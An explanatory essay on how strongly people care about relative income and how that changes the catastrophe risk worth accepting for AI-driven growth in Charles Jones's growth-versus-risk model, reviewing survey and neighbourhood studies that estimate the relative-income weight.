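# How strongly people care about relative income, and what it does to the catastrophe risk worth taking for AI growth

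## Growth-versus-risk models and the place of relative income in them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make rich economies grow several times faster than they have over the past century and a half, but many researchers think it could also lead to human extinction. A few economic models estimate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for that growth. The answer depends heavily on how much extra income benefits people who already have a fair amount. Modellers usually make the standard assumption that a person's wellbeing depends on their own consumption and not on other people's.

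The standard assumption may be wrong, because part of the pleasure of a raise may come from getting ahead of colleagues or neighbours, and growth that enriches everybody leaves nobody further ahead. The relative-income weight α, which economists also call the degree of positionality, is the share of a person's gain from extra income that disappears when everyone they compare themselves with gains in the same proportion. The standard assumption holds if α is zero. If α is well above zero, growth for everyone is worth less than one would infer from individuals who got richer on their own, and the risk worth running for it may be smaller too.

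### Jones's question

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, posed the best-known version of the question. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposed that AI could raise growth in consumption per person to 10 percent a year, and asked what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), a talk on a follow-up paper, Jones called it the Oppenheimer question: should we develop AI if growth jumps to 10 percent when nothing goes wrong, but there is a small one-time chance that AI kills everyone?

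The United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate consumption doubles every 35 years, compared with every seven years at 10 percent. Jones deliberately chose 10 percent as a generous assumption about AI's effect on growth.

To set consumption against death, both have to be in the same unit. Jones uses the utility function that macroeconomists reach for most often, constant relative risk aversion:

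u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of it. The curvature, γ, governs how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At γ = 1 every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich the person already is. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the doubling before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. Sums that shrink like this converge, so for any γ above 1 utility has a ceiling, and the ceiling is ū. A person with infinite consumption would still get only ū a year. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling at all. (The form owes its name to attitudes to gambling: someone with this utility function, leaving aside the risk of death, takes the same view of a bet on a tenth of their consumption whether they are poor or rich.)

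The constant ū has a second job. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and when γ is above 1 the other term in the formula is negative, so without a positive constant nobody would prefer living to dying. How large the constant should be is an empirical matter, and Jones settles it with the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the total wellbeing a person gets from a year of life. Dividing it by u′(c), the wellbeing that one more dollar would bring, converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. The evidence for v comes from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their chance of dying, scaled up to one death. American policymakers use about $10 million, which means, as Jones puts it in the follow-up, that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000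 to a person. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so $10 million works out to $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by annual consumption per person, around $40,000, gives a v of about 6.

With today's consumption set to 1, v = 6 implies that the constant ū is 6 at γ = 1, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. At γ = 2, an average American therefore already has 6 of the 7 units of wellbeing that any amount of consumption could bring, and most of Jones's results follow from this.

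### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones builds two models. The simpler one is about how long to keep using an AI that is dangerous for as long as it runs. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones collapses the timing, so that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once and the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The only thing left to choose is T, the number of years' worth of use, and expected welfare is proportional to

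e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

where the first factor is the chance of surviving and c₀ is consumption today. One more year of use brings a gain of g, measured as a share of consumption. It costs a chance δ of losing lives worth v each. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel, and the rule is to go on until

v(c) = g/δ

The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their well-being while being alive matters to them as much as before. Eventually v reaches the ratio on the right-hand side, and it is then best to stop taking catastrophe risks for AI growth.

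With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the ratio is 10 and v has to rise from 6 to 10. At γ = 1, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has multiplied by about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of losing everything adds up to 33 percent. For comparison, American income per person has grown roughly 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after a gain of just 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3, the stopping point comes after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

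A small change in the yearly risk matters as much as the curvature of utility. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the ratio drops to 5, which is below today's value of life, so the best T is zero for every γ in the set. Nobody has measured the yearly risk, yet raising it by one percentage point would move someone with logarithmic utility from accepting a 33 percent chance of catastrophe to accepting none.

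### A one-time gamble

Jones's other model avoids the yearly risk altogether. Society faces a single probability δ of extinction at the moment it adopts the AI. If people survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The acceptable risk, δ*, is the probability at which adopting and refusing come out equal:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Welfare here is the sum of everyone's utility over all future years, with each year counting about 2 percent less than the one before. Half of that discount reflects impatience, net of births, and half reflects ordinary mortality.

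When γ = 2, the discounted sum is 325 units per person without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. Success adds 16.7 units and extinction would forfeit the whole sum, so the break-even risk, δ*, is 16.7 divided by 341.7, or 4.9 percent. Even if consumption became infinite on the first day, the sum could not exceed 350, and δ* would rise only to 7.1 percent. The table compares these results with those of the running-time model.

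| Curvature γ | Total risk taken when AI runs until v = g/δ (yearly risk 1%) | δ* for 10% growth | δ* for infinite consumption at once | δ* for 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for δ*) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones computes the top row of δ* at γ = 1.01, where utility is slightly more curved than the logarithm. At exactly γ = 1, δ* is 36 percent for 10 percent growth and 100 percent for infinite consumption, so a planner with logarithmic utility would take any gamble short of certain death to get infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and counts it as a reason to prefer γ above 1, as much of the economic literature does.

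The last column adds medical gains, since an AI that can speed up growth fivefold can presumably cure some diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling on utility does not limit the value of extra years of life. They trade against extinction risk one for one, and δ* rises to between a quarter and a third for the more curved functions. This column should be kept separate from the others in what follows, because α concerns income and does not change the gain from longer lives, whatever its size.

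The percentages depend on assumed inputs. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", and the 10 percent growth rate is also an assumption. The one-time model does without the made-up risk but keeps the assumed growth. Both versions leave out the possibility that spending on safety, or waiting, might lower the risk. The planner in these models is also indifferent between a tenth of humanity dying for certain and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, though many people feel that the second is much worse. The direction of the results is more reliable than any single entry, since the acceptable risk falls as γ rises in every column of the table. The size of the fall depends on what AI brings. Moving from the top row to γ = 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of seven or eight when AI brings 10 percent growth and nothing else, by a factor of about 13 when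 consumption becomes infinite, and only by half when AI also halves mortality.

### Later models

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask the same question with different inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and that the discount rate is 3 percent. A planner would then tolerate an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent at a curvature of 1, 0.28 percent at 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at 2.

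That last figure is several thousand times smaller than Jones's 4.9 percent for the same curvature, even though growth is three times as fast. The gap comes from the value of life, v. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence consumption and start from today's level, rather than fitting their utility function to v = 6. All three of their results fit a starting point of about 47,000 subsistence units, which looks like annual consumption in dollars with subsistence at one dollar. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. With v = 6 and everything else in their set-up unchanged, the tolerable risk is near 8 percent. The tolerable risk in these models therefore depends as much on v as on γ, so δ* is hard to interpret unless v is also given.

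Most other work from 2026 addresses different questions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the benefit in years of life for people now living. He supposes that success would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, in which case launching immediately lengthens the average life as long as the risk of universal death is below 97 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that split their resources between speed and safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies rules that cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and reports the risk and the value of AI services side by side without converting one into the other. Jones's setup remains the natural one for studying the effect of relative income because it has an explicit exchange rate between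 consumption and survival.

Two recent papers come close to the subject of income comparison but don't address it. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an ordinary household's share of consumption can shrink even while total consumption rises sharply, because more of the total goes to the owners of AI. The concern there is what the household will be able to buy, not how it compares with others. Growiec and Prettner write down a general welfare function in which a planner may dislike inequality, but they leave the inequality term out of their calculations. A planner's dislike of inequality also differs from a person's dislike of being behind, since the planner could object to a gap that nobody in the society had noticed.

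### Putting other people into the utility function

The idea that income is partly a matter of rank is much older than any of this. Economists usually trace it to Thorstein Veblen's writing on status in 1899 and James Duesenberry's work of 1949. The version that most empirical researchers now start from is in a survey article by three economists, prompted by the puzzle that average happiness in rich countries had stayed roughly flat while incomes rose. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, write a person's utility as

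U = β₁ ln y + β₂ ln(y/y*)

plus terms for working hours and personal characteristics. The person's own income is y. The comparison income, y*, is the income of the people they measure themselves against, usually an average. Those people are the reference group, and the equation leaves open who they are: family, colleagues, neighbours, a region, a whole country, even people across several countries. The same machinery can handle a person who compares today's income with their own past income and gets used to being richer. Habituation of that kind can also eat up the benefits of growth, but it works through time instead of through other people, and α does not include it.

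Suppose one person's income rises by a small proportion x and nobody else's changes. Utility goes up by (β₁ + β₂)x, since the raise buys more and also improves the person's standing. Now suppose that everyone's income rises by x. The ratio y/y* stays where it was, the standing term contributes nothing, and utility goes up by β₁x only. The share that has gone missing is

α = β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)

Researchers do not observe β₁ and β₂ directly, but they can estimate them from survey data. Multiplying out the equation gives U = (β₁ + β₂) ln y − β₂ ln y*, which is a regression of reported wellbeing on the logarithms of own income and others' income. The coefficient on own income is the own-income slope, β₁ + β₂, and the coefficient on others' income is −β₂, so α is the second coefficient, with its sign reversed, divided by the first. Because α is a ratio, the units of the wellbeing scale cancel, which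 makes α comparable between a study that scores life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and one that uses a three-point happiness question. This method still assumes that the survey answers track utility. Clark and colleagues adopt that assumption as a working hypothesis and defend it separately.

An invented example shows what different values mean. Say the own-income slope is 0.60 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. Someone whose income doubles while everybody else's stands still gains 0.60 × ln 2, or about 0.42 points. Now double everyone's income:

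- With α = 0, the coefficient on others' income is zero and each person still gains 0.42 points. Only absolute income counts.
- With α = 0.5, the coefficient is −0.30 and each person gains 0.21. Half of the private benefit was standing.
- With α = 1, the coefficient is −0.60 and nobody gains anything. Income is purely a race, and a general doubling leaves every runner in place.
- With α = 1.5, the coefficient is −0.90 and everyone ends up 0.21 points worse off.

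The last case is hard to believe as a description of what people want, because it implies that destroying part of everyone's income could make a whole population happier. When a regression produces a value above 1, the likelier explanation is that others' income has picked up something besides comparison. Clark and colleagues mention that prices may rise when incomes rise generally, so that a person whose own pay has stayed the same can buy less. A regression would count that effect as comparison even if no envy was involved. Benefits of having rich neighbours, such as better services, would push the estimate down and could even make it negative.

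### Three ways to write it down

The logarithmic equation suits survey work, but a growth model needs a form that also allows for γ. Three such forms are common. In each, c is a person's own consumption and c̄ is the reference group's consumption.

- Ratio form: u(c / c̄^α), own consumption divided by a power of others'.
- Difference form: u(c − α·c̄), own consumption minus a fraction of others'.
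- Additive form: u(c) + s(c/c̄), an absolute term plus a separate comparison term s.

In both the ratio and difference forms, a small rise in consumption is worth a fraction α less to a person at the average if everyone else gets it too. The two forms give different results for large changes. In the ratio form with α = 0.5, a fourfold rise for everyone is worth as much to a person as a twofold rise for that person alone, at any level of income and for any γ. In the difference form with logarithmic utility and the same α, a doubling for everyone is worth 37 percent less to a person at the average than a doubling for that person alone, compared with 50 percent less for a small rise. The share lost in the difference form therefore depends on the size of the change, which matters when the growth in question is 50-fold.

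The additive form reduces to the Clark equation, with a constant α, when both terms are logarithms. Otherwise α changes with income. Clark and colleagues use a different absolute term in their main diagram, y/(y + A), where A is a positive constant. This term levels off as income grows, but the comparison term does not. If the weights are set so that α is 0.5 when income equals A, then α is 0.75 at ten times that income and 0.96 at a hundred times. Any absolute term with γ above 1 behaves in the same way next to a logarithmic comparison term. In that case, an α estimated at today's incomes could be far too low for the incomes that Jones's gamble is meant to achieve. Today's survey data cannot settle this directly, because nobody has lived in a country with 50 times the present American income.

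### Why ordinary choices do not reveal α

Economists normally infer what people value from their choices, which works tolerably well for γ but fails for α. Someone deciding whether to work overtime, take a better-paid job or buy insurance is choosing among different values of y, while y* stays the same because one person's overtime does not change what the neighbours earn. The term −β₂ ln y* in the regression equation is therefore identical under every option, and the decision depends only on the sum β₁ + β₂.

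A worker with α = 0, who cares only about what money buys, and a worker with α = 0.9, who cares almost entirely about being ahead, will make the same choices about their own income if they have the same own-income slope. For example, they will give the same answer when offered an extra shift at a given wage. They would disagree about a policy that made the whole country richer, but people don't face that choice when they shop or take a job. The ratio form has the same property with any curvature. When c̄ is fixed, others' consumption multiplies the part of utility that depends on income by a constant, which does not change how a person ranks jobs, purchases or bets on income.

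Much of the evidence for the $10 million value of life comes from workers who take more dangerous jobs for higher pay. These workers gain income relative to others as well as in absolute terms, so v = 6 measures the value of life in dollars gained while everyone else's income stays the same.

A few real decisions change a person's comparison income, such as moving to a richer or poorer district, or to an employer where they will be the best or worst paid. These choices carry some information about α, but someone may have moved for the district's schools, rents or commute, or for the employer's prospects. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. Some compare the reported life satisfaction of people who have similar incomes but different comparison incomes. Others describe imaginary societies, state the respondent's income and everyone else's in each, and ask which society the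 respondent would rather live in.

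## Happiness surveys that compare people with similar others

Many estimates of α come from surveys that ask people how much they earn and how satisfied they are with their lives or jobs. Researchers compare the satisfaction of people who earn about the same but whose peers earn more or less.

### From survey answers to α

The survey records each respondent's income and a satisfaction score, which is often a single answer on a scale from 0 to 10. It rarely records what the respondent's peers earn, so researchers have to construct a comparison income. Clark and colleagues describe two methods. Researchers can sort people into groups, such as everyone aged 35 to 44 with 12 years of education in one region, and use the average income in each person's group. Or they can fit a wage equation, which predicts pay from characteristics like age, education, occupation and region, and use each respondent's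 predicted wage as the comparison income.

Researchers then run the regression from the previous section, with control variables such as health, working hours and family size, and calculate α from the ratio of the two income coefficients. Because satisfaction scores come in steps, they often use an ordered probit, a regression that treats each answer as a rough measure of an underlying continuous level of satisfaction. Its coefficients are in different units from the survey's scale, but the units cancel in the ratio.

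Age and education may affect satisfaction for reasons unrelated to peers' pay, so the regression should control for them, but researchers also use them to construct comparison income. If the controls describe the reference groups in full detail, they account for every difference in comparison income, so its effect can't be estimated. Researchers therefore leave out some of the characteristics or enter them in a simpler form. To estimate α this way, they have to assume that whatever they left out affects satisfaction only through comparison.

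### British employees

In *Satisfaction and Comparison Income* (1995, published in a journal in 1996), Clark and Oswald applied the wage-equation method to about 5,000 employees surveyed in late 1991 for the British Household Panel Survey. The employees rated their jobs overall from 1 to 7, and almost a third gave a 7. Clark and Oswald predicted each person's monthly pay from a long list of characteristics, with separate terms for 77 occupations and 61 industries. Their satisfaction regression had much coarser controls for occupation and industry, and it left out education.

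Before Clark and Oswald added comparison income to their regression, own pay barely predicted job satisfaction, with a coefficient of −0.02. Once they added it, measured as predicted pay, the coefficient was 0.11 on own pay and −0.20 on predicted pay. That puts α at 1.8, which would mean that a general pay rise makes workers worse off. Clark and Oswald could not reject the hypothesis that the two coefficients are equal and opposite, so an α of 1 also fits the data. Much larger values fit too, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient on own pay runs from about 0.01 to 0.21. Even with the coefficient on predicted pay fixed at −0.20, that range allows an α anywhere from 1 to 17.

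Clark and Oswald knew that predicted pay might reflect some flaw in their wage equation, so they tried a second measure from an official earnings survey, the average pay of people of the same sex who worked similar hours. Its coefficient was −0.26, close to the first result, but the coefficient on own pay fell to −0.001, which is too close to zero to divide by usefully. The second measure therefore makes it more credible that comparison affects job satisfaction but doesn't help estimate the size of α.

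Job satisfaction is also an awkward outcome for this purpose. Most of what a wage buys, people enjoy outside work, and a question about the job may not register a better house or a longer holiday. The own-income slope would then omit much of the absolute value of income, and α would come out too high. Clark and Oswald themselves treat satisfaction with work as only one part of a person's wellbeing. When they switched to the same employees' ratings of their pay, the coefficients were 0.77 and −0.31, and α dropped to 0.40. (They also cite an American study in which 600 airline employees showed roughly the opposite pattern: the market wage mattered almost as much as own pay for satisfaction with pay, and had no clear effect on satisfaction with the work.)

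Education also complicates the estimates. British graduates were much less satisfied with their jobs than people on the same pay with few or no qualifications, perhaps because education raises expectations. Graduates also have high predicted pay, so in a regression that omits education, their disappointment could look like an effect of comparison. Clark and Oswald report that the coefficient on comparison income stays negative and significant when they include education, but the coefficient on own pay is no longer significant, which makes the ratio even less certain.

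### German households

Answers to a question about life as a whole should reflect what income buys outside work. *Income and Well-being* (Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2002) uses such a question from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which about 16,000 people answered between 1992 and 1997. The average answer was 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper divides people into 50 reference groups by education (five levels), age (five bands) and residence in East or West Germany, and uses the average family income in each group as the comparison income. The figures below are from this working paper, which preceded the 2005 journal article.

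| Study and outcome | Own-income slope | Coefficient on comparison income | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Oswald, job satisfaction | 0.11 | −0.20 | 1.8 |
| Clark and Oswald, job satisfaction with a broader set of job controls | 0.12 | −0.26 | 2.2 |
| Clark and Oswald, satisfaction with pay | 0.77 | −0.31 | 0.40 |
| Ferrer-i-Carbonell, life satisfaction, all Germany | 0.248 | −0.226 | 0.91 |
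| Ferrer-i-Carbonell, West Germany | 0.167 | −0.206 | 1.23 |
| Ferrer-i-Carbonell, East Germany | 0.333 | −0.244 | 0.73 |
| Ferrer-i-Carbonell, all Germany, using the gap between own and comparison income | 0.247 | −0.138 | 0.56 |

Ferrer-i-Carbonell concluded from the result for all Germany, 0.91, that people gain almost no life satisfaction when all incomes in their reference group rise together. The lower value in the East fits the idea that absolute income matters more to poorer people, although the eastern comparison coefficient is not quite statistically significant.

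The first reason to doubt the 0.91 is the last row of the table, which comes from a regression that uses ln y − ln y* in place of ln y*. This only rearranges the terms, so the same data should give the same α, but the result is 0.56. The reported fit suggests that 0.56 is the better estimate. Adding a variable can't worsen the best fit of a model of this kind, yet the regression behind the 0.91 fits worse than the one with no comparison income at all (a log-likelihood of −124,252 against −124,201, where closer to zero is better). The software probably stopped before it reached the best estimates. The rearranged version fits slightly better than either, at −124,199, but its comparison coefficient is imprecise enough to allow values of α from near zero to just above 1.

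The second reason concerns the own-income slope. Cheerful or able people may earn more and also report higher satisfaction, which would make income look more valuable than it is. To allow for this, Ferrer-i-Carbonell included each person's average income over the six years as well as their income in the current year. The slope of 0.25 therefore describes how satisfaction changes when someone's income departs from its usual level. The coefficient on average income is larger, at 0.46. Ferrer-i-Carbonell treats it as a statistical correction for personality but acknowledges that it could have an economic meaning. If it is larger because lasting income matters more than one good year, the slope for lasting income is the sum of the two, about 0.70, and α is only 0.32, or 0.20 in the rearranged version.

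We don't know how much of the 0.46 is due to personality, so the same German data are compatible with central estimates from 0.2 to 0.9. The low end deserves some weight for Jones's question, because growth in that model is permanent and people would come to see the higher income as their usual income.

Ferrer-i-Carbonell also found that having an income below the group's average was associated with lower satisfaction, while having one above it brought no significant benefit. The coefficients imply an α of about 0.65 for people below the average and 0.44 for people above it, though the second figure is very uncertain. An American study by Michael McBride, which compared people with others within five years of their own age, found instead that peers' income mattered more to the rich than to the poor. So it is hard to say whether α rises or falls as people move up within their group.

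Other evidence makes it less likely that the whole pattern arises because people in richer groups rate their satisfaction more strictly. The Leyden school, a group of Dutch economists, asked people what income they would call good, sufficient or bad. Clark and colleagues report that people with richer reference groups named higher amounts. More recent research links comparison income to depression and physical pain. Neither result gives a value for α, because calculating α requires an own-income slope in the same units.

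### Error in measured income

People misremember their incomes, leave out bonuses, or round. A comparison income is an average over many people, so most of these mistakes cancel out, but they remain in each person's own figure. Random error in a variable pulls its coefficient towards zero. The own-income slope is the denominator of α, so the error is usually expected to make α too large.

In the previous section's invented example, the true own-income slope is 0.60 and the true comparison coefficient is −0.30, so α is 0.5. If, after controlling for everything else in the regression, 60 percent of the remaining variation in reported income is real and the rest is error, the estimated slope shrinks to 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the comparison coefficient stays at −0.30, α appears to be 0.83, and in general the estimate is α/r, where r is the share of the remaining variation that is real.

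But the comparison coefficient often changes too. Among people who report a low income but belong to a well-paid group, some really are poorly paid and others have under-reported. On average they are better off than they say, and so more satisfied than their reported income would suggest. Membership of a well-paid group therefore goes with higher satisfaction for a reason unrelated to comparison. If true own income rises one for one with the group's average, the comparison coefficient rises by the full 0.24 that the own-income slope has lost, from −0.30 to −0.06, and α appears to be 0.06/0.36, or 0.17. The formula for the apparent α in this case is 1 − (1 − α)/r. The same amount of error can thus turn a true α of 0.5 into 0.83 or 0.17, depending on what else is in the regression.

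The German regressions are closer to the first case because they include each person's average income, which absorbs most of what the current-year slope loses. Error also probably makes up more of the year-to-year changes in income than of the lasting differences between people, so the slope of 0.25 may be well below the true value, and the α based on it may be too high. The British regressions are closer to the second case because a predicted wage rises one for one with actual pay by construction.

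That affects how to read an α above 1. Clark and Oswald noticed that most of their regressions imply a loss from a general pay rise, and suggested error in reported pay as one possible explanation. But in the second case, the two coefficients still add up to the correct total of 0.30 (0.36 − 0.06, the same as 0.60 − 0.30). Random error alone cannot turn a true gain from general growth into an apparent loss. Their other suggestions avoid this problem. Better-paid jobs may demand more effort, which the survey did not measure. Workers with high standing among their colleagues may in effect accept lower pay in exchange for it, as the economist Robert Frank has theorized. Or satisfaction may respond more to changes in pay than to its level.

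### Other people's pay as news about one's own

A colleague's promotion can irritate and encourage people at the same time. It puts the colleague ahead of them, but it also shows what the firm pays people who do well, and they might be promoted next. The economist Albert Hirschman described this second effect in 1973. In the regressions, it counteracts the effect of comparison, because higher peer income raises people's satisfaction by raising their expectations of their own future income.

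In the invented example, suppose comparison contributes −0.30 to the coefficient and good news contributes +0.12. The researcher then estimates −0.18 and gets an α of 0.3 instead of the correct 0.5. If good news has a larger effect than comparison, the coefficient turns positive and α appears negative.

*Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) summarises Claudia Senik's earlier findings that people in Russia, the formerly communist countries of Europe and the United States were more satisfied with life when others in their occupation earned more. Incomes in these places are mobile or uncertain, so other people's earnings reveal more about what a person may earn in future. *Income distribution and well-being* (2005), a survey of this literature, also treats perceived mobility as central, since it determines how far people take the incomes of others as a sign of their own opportunities.

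The clearest case is inside firms. In *Job satisfaction and co-worker wages*, Clark, Kristensen and Westergaard-Nielsen linked Danish workers' survey answers to the pay of their colleagues at the same workplace. Workers were more satisfied with their jobs when their colleagues earned more, and this was especially true of men and private-sector workers. The three economists argue that colleagues' higher pay causes some jealousy, but that this is outweighed because workers take it as a sign of what they could earn in the future.

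These workers are pleased because they expect a raise, and a growth model already counts the raise when it arrives. Treating their anticipation as a separate benefit of other people's wealth would count the same income twice, so their reaction doesn't show that α is negative in the sense the model needs. The relevant α excludes the effect of learning about one's own future income from other people's pay. Estimates from mobile societies, or from reference groups of colleagues, include this effect, so they are probably too low.

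### Rank in place of an average

All of these regressions summarise the peer group by its average income, but someone might care instead about how many of their peers earn less than they do. Rank measures this, running from zero for the lowest income in the group to one for the highest. Clark and colleagues describe British workplace data in which, at a given wage, employees who ranked higher in their firm's pay distribution were more satisfied with their pay, influence, achievement and respect.

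Researchers applied the same idea to more than 12,000 adults in the British Household Panel Survey and found that rank predicted life satisfaction better than relative pay did. The result held in regressions that tracked the same people over time, so fixed differences in personality can't explain it. People also seemed to compare themselves mainly with those most similar to them and those slightly above them, much as the West Germans did.

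A rank effect is purely relative, because nobody changes rank if every income rises by 10 percent. But a strong rank coefficient does not necessarily imply a high α. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because the number of people someone overtakes with a raise depends on how many have similar incomes. Suppose the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. A 10 percent raise then lifts a person in the middle by about 6 percentiles, but lifts someone at the 95th percentile by only 1.4, because few people have incomes just above theirs.

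Suppose life satisfaction depends on income rank with a coefficient of 0.6 and on the logarithm of absolute income with a coefficient of 0.2. Then α, the share of the benefit from a small raise that comes from rank, is 0.67 for someone in the middle of the income distribution and 0.34 for someone at the 95th percentile, even though both have the same preferences. A planner would have to average α over the distribution, and the result would differ in a country with more or less inequality.

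The conversion also needs a reliable coefficient on absolute income, but income and rank rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Theory does not settle how much each matters either. *Relativity, Rank, and the Utility of Income* (Rablen, 2008) presents a model in which people judge their income against one level they regard as sufficient and another they regard as good, both of which depend on rank. In its simplest version, with no memory of past incomes, utility equals rank, so α is 1 for everybody. This value is assumed, because Rablen believes absolute utility exists but leaves it out to keep the model simple.

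### Whom people say they compare with

Researchers usually choose the reference group themselves, and there is little evidence on whether respondents would recognise it as their own. The European Social Survey asked people how they compare incomes in 2006 and 2007, and Clark and Senik analysed the answers of some 19,000 people in paid work in 18 countries. A quarter said that comparing their income with other people's was "not at all important", and only 5 percent chose the top of the seven-point scale.

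The survey then asked whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Work colleagues | 36% |
| Friends | 15% |
| Family members | 6% |
| Others | 7% |
| Don't compare | 36% |

More than half of those who named anyone named colleagues. The question followed items about work and job satisfaction, which may have brought colleagues to mind. In rural China, by contrast, about 70 percent of respondents in a household survey named their own village, according to Clark et al.

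People who put more weight on comparisons were less happy on average, which Clark and Senik take as a sign that most comparisons are with people who earn more. Those who compared themselves with friends were the least happy, while those who chose colleagues were happier than those who chose any other group, which is expected if colleagues' high pay also suggests that one's own pay could rise. However, these answers don't give a value for α. People may be unaware of their envy or reluctant to admit it, and those who call comparison important haven't said how much income they would give up for a higher relative income.

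The answers cast doubt on the reference groups in the regressions. Few Europeans compare their incomes with those of everyone of their own age and education. If the average for such a group is only a rough guide to the incomes people compare themselves with, the comparison coefficient will tend to shrink towards zero and α will be too low. α could also be too high, if the group's average is correlated with something else that lowers satisfaction, such as the expectations that come with a degree. An average α also hides large differences between people, because a third of respondents say they compare with nobody.

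The survey did not offer neighbours as an option, so respondents who compare themselves with their neighbours would have had to answer "friends" or "others", which together drew 22 percent.

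## Neighbours' earnings and natural experiments on comparison

Neighbours are nevertheless the reference group that researchers use most often, according to *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2017). They have a practical advantage over groups defined by age and education. Two people with the same job and qualifications get the same predicted wage, but one may live in a rich district and the other in a poor one, and census offices publish average incomes for both. Researchers can therefore control fully for a person's own characteristics and still have differences in comparison income to study.

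### Luttmer's study of American couples

The best-known study of this kind, *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004), used a US survey that interviewed about 10,000 people in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Respondents rated how things were "these days" from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). The main sample is limited to people with a spouse or live-in partner at both interviews. Luttmer averaged each respondent's answers with the partner's, which left 8,944 observations.

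Luttmer matched each couple to a census area with about 150,000 inhabitants on average, so most of the "neighbours" in the study are strangers to each other. He predicted earnings in each area from its 1990 mix of industries and occupations and the average national pay for each combination, leaving out data from the area's own state. An area with many electrical engineers, for example, gets a high figure if engineers earn a lot in the rest of the country. This method screens out local events, such as a good mayor making a town both richer and happier, because they don't raise engineers' pay nationwide.

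Luttmer then regressed people's happiness on the logarithms of their neighbours' earnings and their own household income, with controls for housing, work, age, ethnicity, education, household size and religion. The coefficients below, with standard errors in brackets, come from the 2004 working paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version, Luttmer (2005), which uses the same happiness question and the same number of observations. Luttmer again concludes in that version that, at a given income, people are less happy when their neighbours earn more.

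| Regression | Neighbours' earnings | Own income | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.208 (0.052) | 0.121 (0.020) | 1.7 |
| Actual local earnings in 1989 instead of predicted earnings | −0.266 (0.057) | 0.124 (0.020) | 2.1 |
| People without partners included | −0.155 (0.042) | 0.121 (0.017) | 1.3 |
| Own income instrumented, housing controls left out | −0.279 (0.067) | 0.365 (0.100) | 0.76 |
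| Individual fixed effects | −0.232 (0.135) | 0.053 (0.052) | too imprecise |
| Individual fixed effects, only people who stayed in their area | 0.212 (1.421) | 0.047 (0.066) | too imprecise |
| Financial worries as the outcome | 0.221 (0.063) | −0.388 (0.034) | 0.57 |

Taken literally, the baseline would mean that general growth makes couples less happy. The instrumented regression implies instead that it makes them happier, but only by about a quarter as much as an equal rise in their own income alone. If a couple's income doubles while their neighbours' earnings stay the same, their happiness rises by 0.25 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 points if everyone's income doubles.

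### Why α falls from 1.7 to 0.76

The coefficient on neighbours' earnings changes only moderately between the two regressions, so α falls mostly because the own-income slope triples.

The slope in the baseline is low partly because the baseline controls for the value of the couple's home and for whether they rent. A couple whose income doubles permanently will probably move somewhere better, and in the baseline the happiness they get from moving counts as an effect of housing instead of income. The coefficient on the logarithm of home value is 0.052. If home value rises in proportion to income, a homeowner's full gain is 0.121 + 0.052 = 0.173, and α falls to 1.2. Renters are 0.18 points less happy than people who own an average home, so the slope would be higher still for couples whose extra income lets them buy their first home.

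The rest of the difference comes from how Luttmer measured people's own income. Reported income contains errors, which flatten the slope, so Luttmer instrumented it, using only the part predicted by the couple's industries and occupations. Occupations also reflect lasting income, which is what matters for Jones's question. But this method works only if jobs affect happiness through pay alone. If well-paid jobs are also more interesting or bring more respect, the slope of 0.365 is too high and α should be above 0.76.

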